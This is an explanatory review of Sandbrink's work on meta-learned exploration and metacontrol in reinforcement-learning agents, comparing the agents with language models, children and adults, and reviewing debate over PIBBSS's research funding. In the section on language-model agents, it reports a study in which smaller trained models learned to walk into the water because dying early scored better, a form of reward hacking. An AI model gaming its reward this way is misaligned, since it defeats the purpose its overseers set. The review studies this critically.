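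By the same criterion, the extrinsic learner would not count as an agent in the bandit experiments. Butlin writes that systems for solving bandit problems "are not generally agents", because pulling an arm does not change the state of the environment. The intrinsic learner has a better claim to being one, since each of the agent's choices becomes its next input and training favours early choices that help later in the life. Sandbrink and colleagues do not discuss this.

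Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that RL systems that search forward through a model of the environment can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. This kind of search would also let a robot foresee its fall, but Sandbrink's agent cannot do it.

### Goals and training rewards

The term "reward function" can mean the signal that a learner receives or the target that behaviour optimises. Sandbrink and colleagues note that if behaviour comes from several sources of motivation, there may be "no one optimisation target". Suppose again that the good arm has moved from position 1 to position 6, and that the intrinsic learner still always chooses arm 1. Once the extrinsic learner has found arm 6, the agent pulls arm 1 half the time and arm 6 the other half. An observer who assumed that the agent was maximising a single quantity would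 conclude that it valued the two arms equally, although neither learner does.

This matters for AI safety because people often infer a system's goals from its training reward. If an AI system also has several sources of motivation, the reward from its latest round of training may be a poor guide to what it will do. Sandbrink and colleagues discuss animals and do not extend the argument to AI. Their model does not demonstrate the problem either, because both of its learners are trained on the same reward and conflict only when a new life differs from the earlier ones.

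### Language-model agents

Language models are a natural place to look because they learn from text before anyone trains them to act. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on bandits with three named arms. They scored each model's regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15. When the names were random strings, two of the models scored about the same as UCB and the third did worse.

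Giving the arms informative names greatly changed the results. When the best arm was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", Qwen3-32B had a regret of at most 0.03. When the researchers swapped those two names, its regret rose to 0.71–0.90, even though payouts were fixed, so one pull of each arm would have revealed the best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, with a regret of 0.17–0.27. As in Sandbrink's second task, prior knowledge helps when it fits the task, but here misleading names also seriously hurt performance.

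Prior knowledge can also protect an agent. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested safe exploration with a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Four large models scored close to the maximum without being trained on the task or told about its dangers. Sandbrink hoped motivation would have this effect, though the models may have reasoned their way to it, or their training data may have included similar grids.

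Training smaller models on the task's reward had the opposite effect. Most learned to head for the water, apparently treating it as the goal. Each step subtracted a point and the water ended the episode, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering. An outer loop that ranks lives by total reward could also favor early death wherever living longer lowers that total.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaMer, the closest counterpart to Sandbrink's method. LaMer trained a language model over series of up to three attempts at the same task. Rewards from later attempts counted towards earlier ones, so the model could learn to use a first attempt to gather information. On MineSweeper, the trained model solved 74.4 percent of boards within three attempts, compared with 55.1 percent for the best ordinary RL method.

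So meta-learned exploration works in systems far larger than a 64-unit network. The safety argument does not carry over, because Jiang and colleagues let the model return to the same starting point after each failure. An agent with a single life gets only one attempt, and on first attempts LaMer solved 44.1 percent of the boards, while ordinary RL solved 52.0 percent. LaMer also did worse on first attempts at an online shopping task, and only slightly better on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

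## What have studies of people added, and how was the work received?

Sandbrink's exploration project ran entirely in simulation, although Sandbrink and colleagues offered it as a model of how animals develop. In two other lines of work, Sandbrink gave similar tasks to people and to trained agents. In the first, agents adapted to changes in how much control they had only if they also learned to predict whether their actions would take effect. Those agents behaved much like people. In the second, children and adults explored in ways that the agents did not. The first is a good example of neuroscience improving an artificial agent, but it did not test the safety use that Sandbrink intends. Supporters of PIBBSS have argued publicly over whether such research produces useful results soon enough, but they were discussing the organisation, not Sandbrink's project.

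### Judging how much control one has

In *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024) use the example of a tennis player to explain why an agent should keep track of controllability, which is how far its chosen actions determine what happens. A player who keeps serving faults may need more practice, which will improve their technique, or may be playing in high wind, which practice won't change. Metacontrol is the skill of judging how much control is worth exerting, and adjusting it.

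A lost point is also ambiguous because the player may have aimed at the wrong spot, or aimed at the right spot and missed. In the second case, the player should keep the plan and work on carrying it out. The action prediction error distinguishes the two cases. It is the difference between how likely the player thought a chosen action was to take effect and whether it did. If the player expects nine serves in ten to go where they are aimed, a serve that does so gives an error of +0.1 and one that goes astray gives −0.9. A run of large negative errors means the player has less control than expected.

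In mammals, neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead near the brain's midline, respond to errors of this kind. To find out what this signal might be for, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2026, *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*) trained people and neural-network RL agents on a task in which controllability changed.

In the task Sandbrink and Summerfield used in 2023, the agent either observes or bets on each turn. If it observes, it sees which option pays but earns nothing. If it bets, it chooses an option and earns whatever that option pays, without seeing the result. In each block of turns, the program has a fixed chance of replacing the agent's bet with a random one.

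The more control an agent has over its bets, the more it can gain from observing. Suppose one of two options gives a point 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. An agent that guesses averages 0.5 points per bet, and one that knows the better option averages 0.9, a gain of 0.4. If the program replaces half the bets with random ones, the informed agent averages only 0.7, and the gain falls to 0.2. If it replaces all of them, there is no gain. Over 20 bets, knowing the better option would add 8 points with full control, 4 with half control and none with no control. Each observation takes the place of a bet, so an agent should observe a good deal when it has full control and never when it has none.

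Ordinary meta-RL agents, which learned from reward alone, did not adjust in this way. The researchers then gave the network one extra unit and trained it to predict the agent's efficacy, meaning how reliably its bets went through. This estimate fed into the part that chose the next action. These agents did adjust, and their performance mirrored that of people. In their recurrent layer, efficacy accounted for the two main directions in which activity varied, a pattern absent from the reward-only network.

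In a second task, the agent could also "sleep" to increase its control. This reversed the relationship, because an agent that already had plenty of control had little reason to seek more. The agents with the extra unit also handled this task, so they had not simply learned to observe more whenever control was high.

In the 2026 abstract, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield write that the agents could solve the task only when designed to predict action prediction errors. That finding applies to the networks they trained, and a network trained on reward alone could in principle learn the same estimate, since having it leads to more reward. A larger network or longer training might be enough. The extra unit probably helps because it gets a clear correction after each bet, whereas total reward also depends on luck and on every other choice in the block.

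People may also judge control by a different method. In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues found that participants compared two models of the environment, an "actor" model that includes their own actions and a "spectator" model that leaves them out. For example, if the light at a pedestrian crossing changes within ten seconds 30 percent of the time whether or not anyone presses the button, the actor model predicts no better than the spectator model, and the button does nothing. This method works even when nobody can see whether an action went through. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between the two models' errors, so evidence from that region fits both accounts.

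### When agents misjudge their control

Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield also trained agents to over- or underestimate controllability. On the figures above, an agent that believes half its bets will fail when all of them go through will value information at half its proper worth and may stop observing too soon. Agents with these distorted estimates behaved abnormally, in ways that partly resembled the behaviour of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. The researchers measured these traits with transdiagnostic questionnaires, which cover symptoms that occur across separate psychiatric diagnoses.

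The authors softened this claim before publication. In the abstract of the September 2024 preprint, *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, they described the agents' behaviour as "matching" that of people with these traits. In the journal, they changed this to "partially matching". In the published abstract, they also no longer presented the method as a way to study "both healthy and pathological" metacontrol. They became more cautious only about the link to mental health, and kept the claim that properly trained agents closely resembled people.

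Even a full match would not have established the cause. It would have shown that misjudging control can produce such behaviour, but anxious people might behave the same way for another reason, such as a stronger dislike of losing. People can also misjudge control in more than one way. In *The resource elasticity of control*, Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar studied how much control people think they can gain by investing more, for instance by spending money, and linked errors in this judgement to some forms of psychopathology. The tennis player needs this judgement too, because a run of faults is a sign of low control but doesn't show whether practice would raise it.

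### Would such an agent wait or ask?

In the Future of Life Institute profile, Sandbrink connects the metacontrol work to AI safety. Sandbrink argues that as AI systems act more on their own, they need to recognise when they lack the information to make a decision, so they can ask a person or delay. An agent that predicts whether its actions will succeed has part of this ability.

The experiments did not test whether it would use the ability in that way. The agents could not hand a decision to a person, and a failed bet did no lasting harm. The first task even favours the opposite of caution, because information is worth little when control is low, so the best strategy is to stop looking and bet blindly. That is sensible when the worst outcome is a failed bet, but a robot whose brakes work half the time should stop. The task with the sleep option is closer to Sandbrink's idea, because an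 agent with little control does best by giving up some immediate reward until its actions become more reliable.

The chance that an action will succeed is also a poor guide to whether it is safe. A robot may predict with certainty that it can open a valve but be unable to predict what will come out. Its predicted chance of success would be high, so it would have no reason to ask for help. Sandbrink mentions extending the method to other kinds of uncertainty and describes safety applications as still to be developed.

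### Children, adults and agents play the same game

Sandbrink and two psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, Eunice Yiu and Alison Gopnik, used a simpler observe-or-bet game in which every bet goes through. Their 2023 paper, *Children Prioritize Purely Exploratory Actions in Observe-Vs.-Bet Tasks*, reported that 56 children aged five to seven observed significantly more than near-optimal solutions or meta-RL agents. Their 2024 paper, *To observe or to bet*, gave full results for 75 children and 60 adults. Another version of the 2023 abstract reports 33 children, so the three counts of children probably come from one growing sample, not separate replications.

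The game has two doors and 12 turns. A kind character worth one coin hides behind one door, and a mean character worth nothing hides behind the other. On each turn, the player either looks behind the doors and earns nothing, or bets on a door and learns the result only at the end. Depending on the group, the better door hid the kind character on 100, 75 or 50 percent of turns. The researchers described these odds to the players in words, without numbers.

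With 75 percent odds, a player who never looks can expect 6 coins. A player who looks once and then bets on that door 11 times can expect about 6.9, because it is the better door three times out of four. A second look lowers this to about 6.3, since it uses a turn and does not improve the player's choice on average. With even odds, looking wastes a turn. The agents had trained on half a million games with odds from 50 to 100 percent, and did not know the odds in any given game. They always looked once, on the first turn. The table shows the average number of looks.

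| How often the better door pays | Best number of looks | Agents | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2.80 | 1.35 |

The excess over the best number of looks is statistically clear only at even odds, for both children and adults. At 100 percent, two of the 25 children looked on every turn and never bet. They account for 24 of the group's 47 looks, and the other 23 children averaged exactly one, the best possible number. The standard error of 0.25 printed for this group must be wrong, because those two children alone would raise it above 0.6. The reported t value of 1.32 is consistent with the larger figure. The averages also don't show that 30 of the 75 children and 25 of the 60 adults never looked at all.

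It is also unclear whether children looked more than adults. Yiu and colleagues report a p value of 0.07 for the difference, but that matches their t value of 1.49 only if the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.14.

The children's bets were more distinctive. After looking, the agents always bet on the door with the most evidence in its favour. The children did so 93 percent of the time when the better door always paid, but only about half the time at odds of 75 and 50 percent. Adults did so 82, 88 and 67 percent of the time at odds of 100, 75 and 50 percent. Yiu and colleagues call the children's behaviour hedging, and argue that it isn't noise because it appeared only when the outcome was uncertain. Splitting bets makes the total more predictable, since a player who stays with one door may have picked the wrong one. But at 75 percent odds it also makes no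 use of what the child has learned. One look followed by 11 evenly split bets earns 5.5 coins on average, which is less than a player earns by never looking.

The agents are therefore more useful as a benchmark than as a model of how people explore. They behaved as a reward-maximiser would after half a million games, while the children had four practice turns and a verbal description. Yiu and colleagues note that adults in earlier studies also observed too much at first but came close to the best strategy over several repetitions, so lack of practice may explain some of the gap between the children and the agents. Motives that the agents don't have may also contribute. Yiu and colleagues leave open whether children look to learn something new or to confirm what they already think.

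The study is also slightly relevant to the exploration project's account of development, in which an agent explores early in life and later settles into habits. In the door game, both children and adults moved from looking towards betting. The odds of looking fell with each turn by about 8 percent for children and about 21 percent for adults. But this happened within a single short game, and the researchers did not follow any children as they grew up.

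### The case for cognitive science, and the doubts

In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, PIBBSS explained why it brings other sciences into AI safety. Engineers can use a mature science to predict how much weight a bridge will bear, but AI developers have no comparable science for determining whether a system is safe. PIBBSS compares making AI safe to making safe vaccines, which required combining immunology, microbiology and epidemiology.

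Sandbrink's metacontrol study is a good small example of what PIBBSS hopes for. It added a training target based on a signal known from the brain, and agents trained with that target solved a task they otherwise failed. Other researchers have tried something similar. *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning* (2026) takes psychological theories in which people sense control by comparing what they predicted with what they perceived, and applies them to agents that must switch between tasks.

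But engineers sometimes find the same ideas on their own. Developers often train language models on human ratings with a method that keeps the new policy close to the old one. Sandbrink and Summerfield liken this to a model of the mind in which deliberate choices stay close to habits. Their references date the engineering method to 2017 and the model of the mind to 2023. So a resemblance between brains and AI systems is weak evidence that studying one will improve the other.

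PIBBSS's supporters disagree mainly about whether basic research will produce useful results soon enough. Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Kidd thought some of the research was unlikely to succeed but might prove critical if more conventional approaches failed or advanced AI took longer to arrive than expected. Kidd considered MATS's own mix of basic and applied research a better overall strategy, and admitted not knowing how to evaluate the more speculative work. Even so, Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might abandon unusual ideas for mainstream research into the inner workings of AI models.

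Clem, who had led that year's fellowship, replied that a better understanding of agency, minds and learning would be valuable in many scenarios, not only the worst ones. Clem also expected basic research to inform practical safety work soon, and thought such research benefited greatly from contact with experiments.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had led it until earlier that year, was more critical of its record, and wrote in the same discussion of not being entirely happy with the concrete research outputs of its first two years, which included Sandbrink's fellowship. Ammann's explanation was that theories need to be tested regularly against real systems and become precise enough to guide design. Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon hardly depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. A member of PIBBSS's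 leadership answered that it would, and thought Carnot and Shannon had probably gained something from the industry around them.

The metacontrol study does well by Ammann's standard because it compared its agents with people and supports a specific design choice. But it came out of Sandbrink's doctorate, not the fellowship, so it is evidence that cognitive science can contribute to alignment but provides little evidence about PIBBSS's programme. The exploration project also produced a design, but that design was compared only with other algorithms.

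The exploration project took two years to go from fellowship to publication, and the metacontrol work took almost three to go from its first conference paper to a journal. That pace is a problem because PIBBSS, in its funding appeal, gave significant weight to superintelligent AI arriving within about 3 to 15 years. If it arrived in about three, there would be time for roughly one such study and very little for turning its results into a safety method.

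### Responses to the project itself

Acceptance at CogSci and the NeurIPS workshop shows that specialists found the exploration paper worth presenting, but it does not guarantee that every number is correct, since both accepted versions contain the inconsistent t values. Sandbrink's profile lists the metacontrol paper as under review at *Nature Neuroscience*, and *PNAS* eventually published it a year and a half after the first preprint.

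PIBBSS listed the exploration paper as one of five research outputs in its fundraising appeal, which had a main target of $3 million. It cited outside reactions to two of the others. A paper on the internal workings of language models had been the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Vox had covered a paper on legal liability for AI harms. PIBBSS gave only the fellowship year and publication venue for Sandbrink's paper.

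Donors and other commenters on the appeal praised PIBBSS for its people and its approach, but none discussed Sandbrink's paper. Kidd named three pieces of work by PIBBSS researchers as highlights, and Sandbrink's was not among them. So neither their praise nor Ammann's dissatisfaction with the early outputs as a group is evidence about the exploration project. The project did continue at EPFL, where Sandbrink's profile mentions supervising a student who was working on extensions of it.
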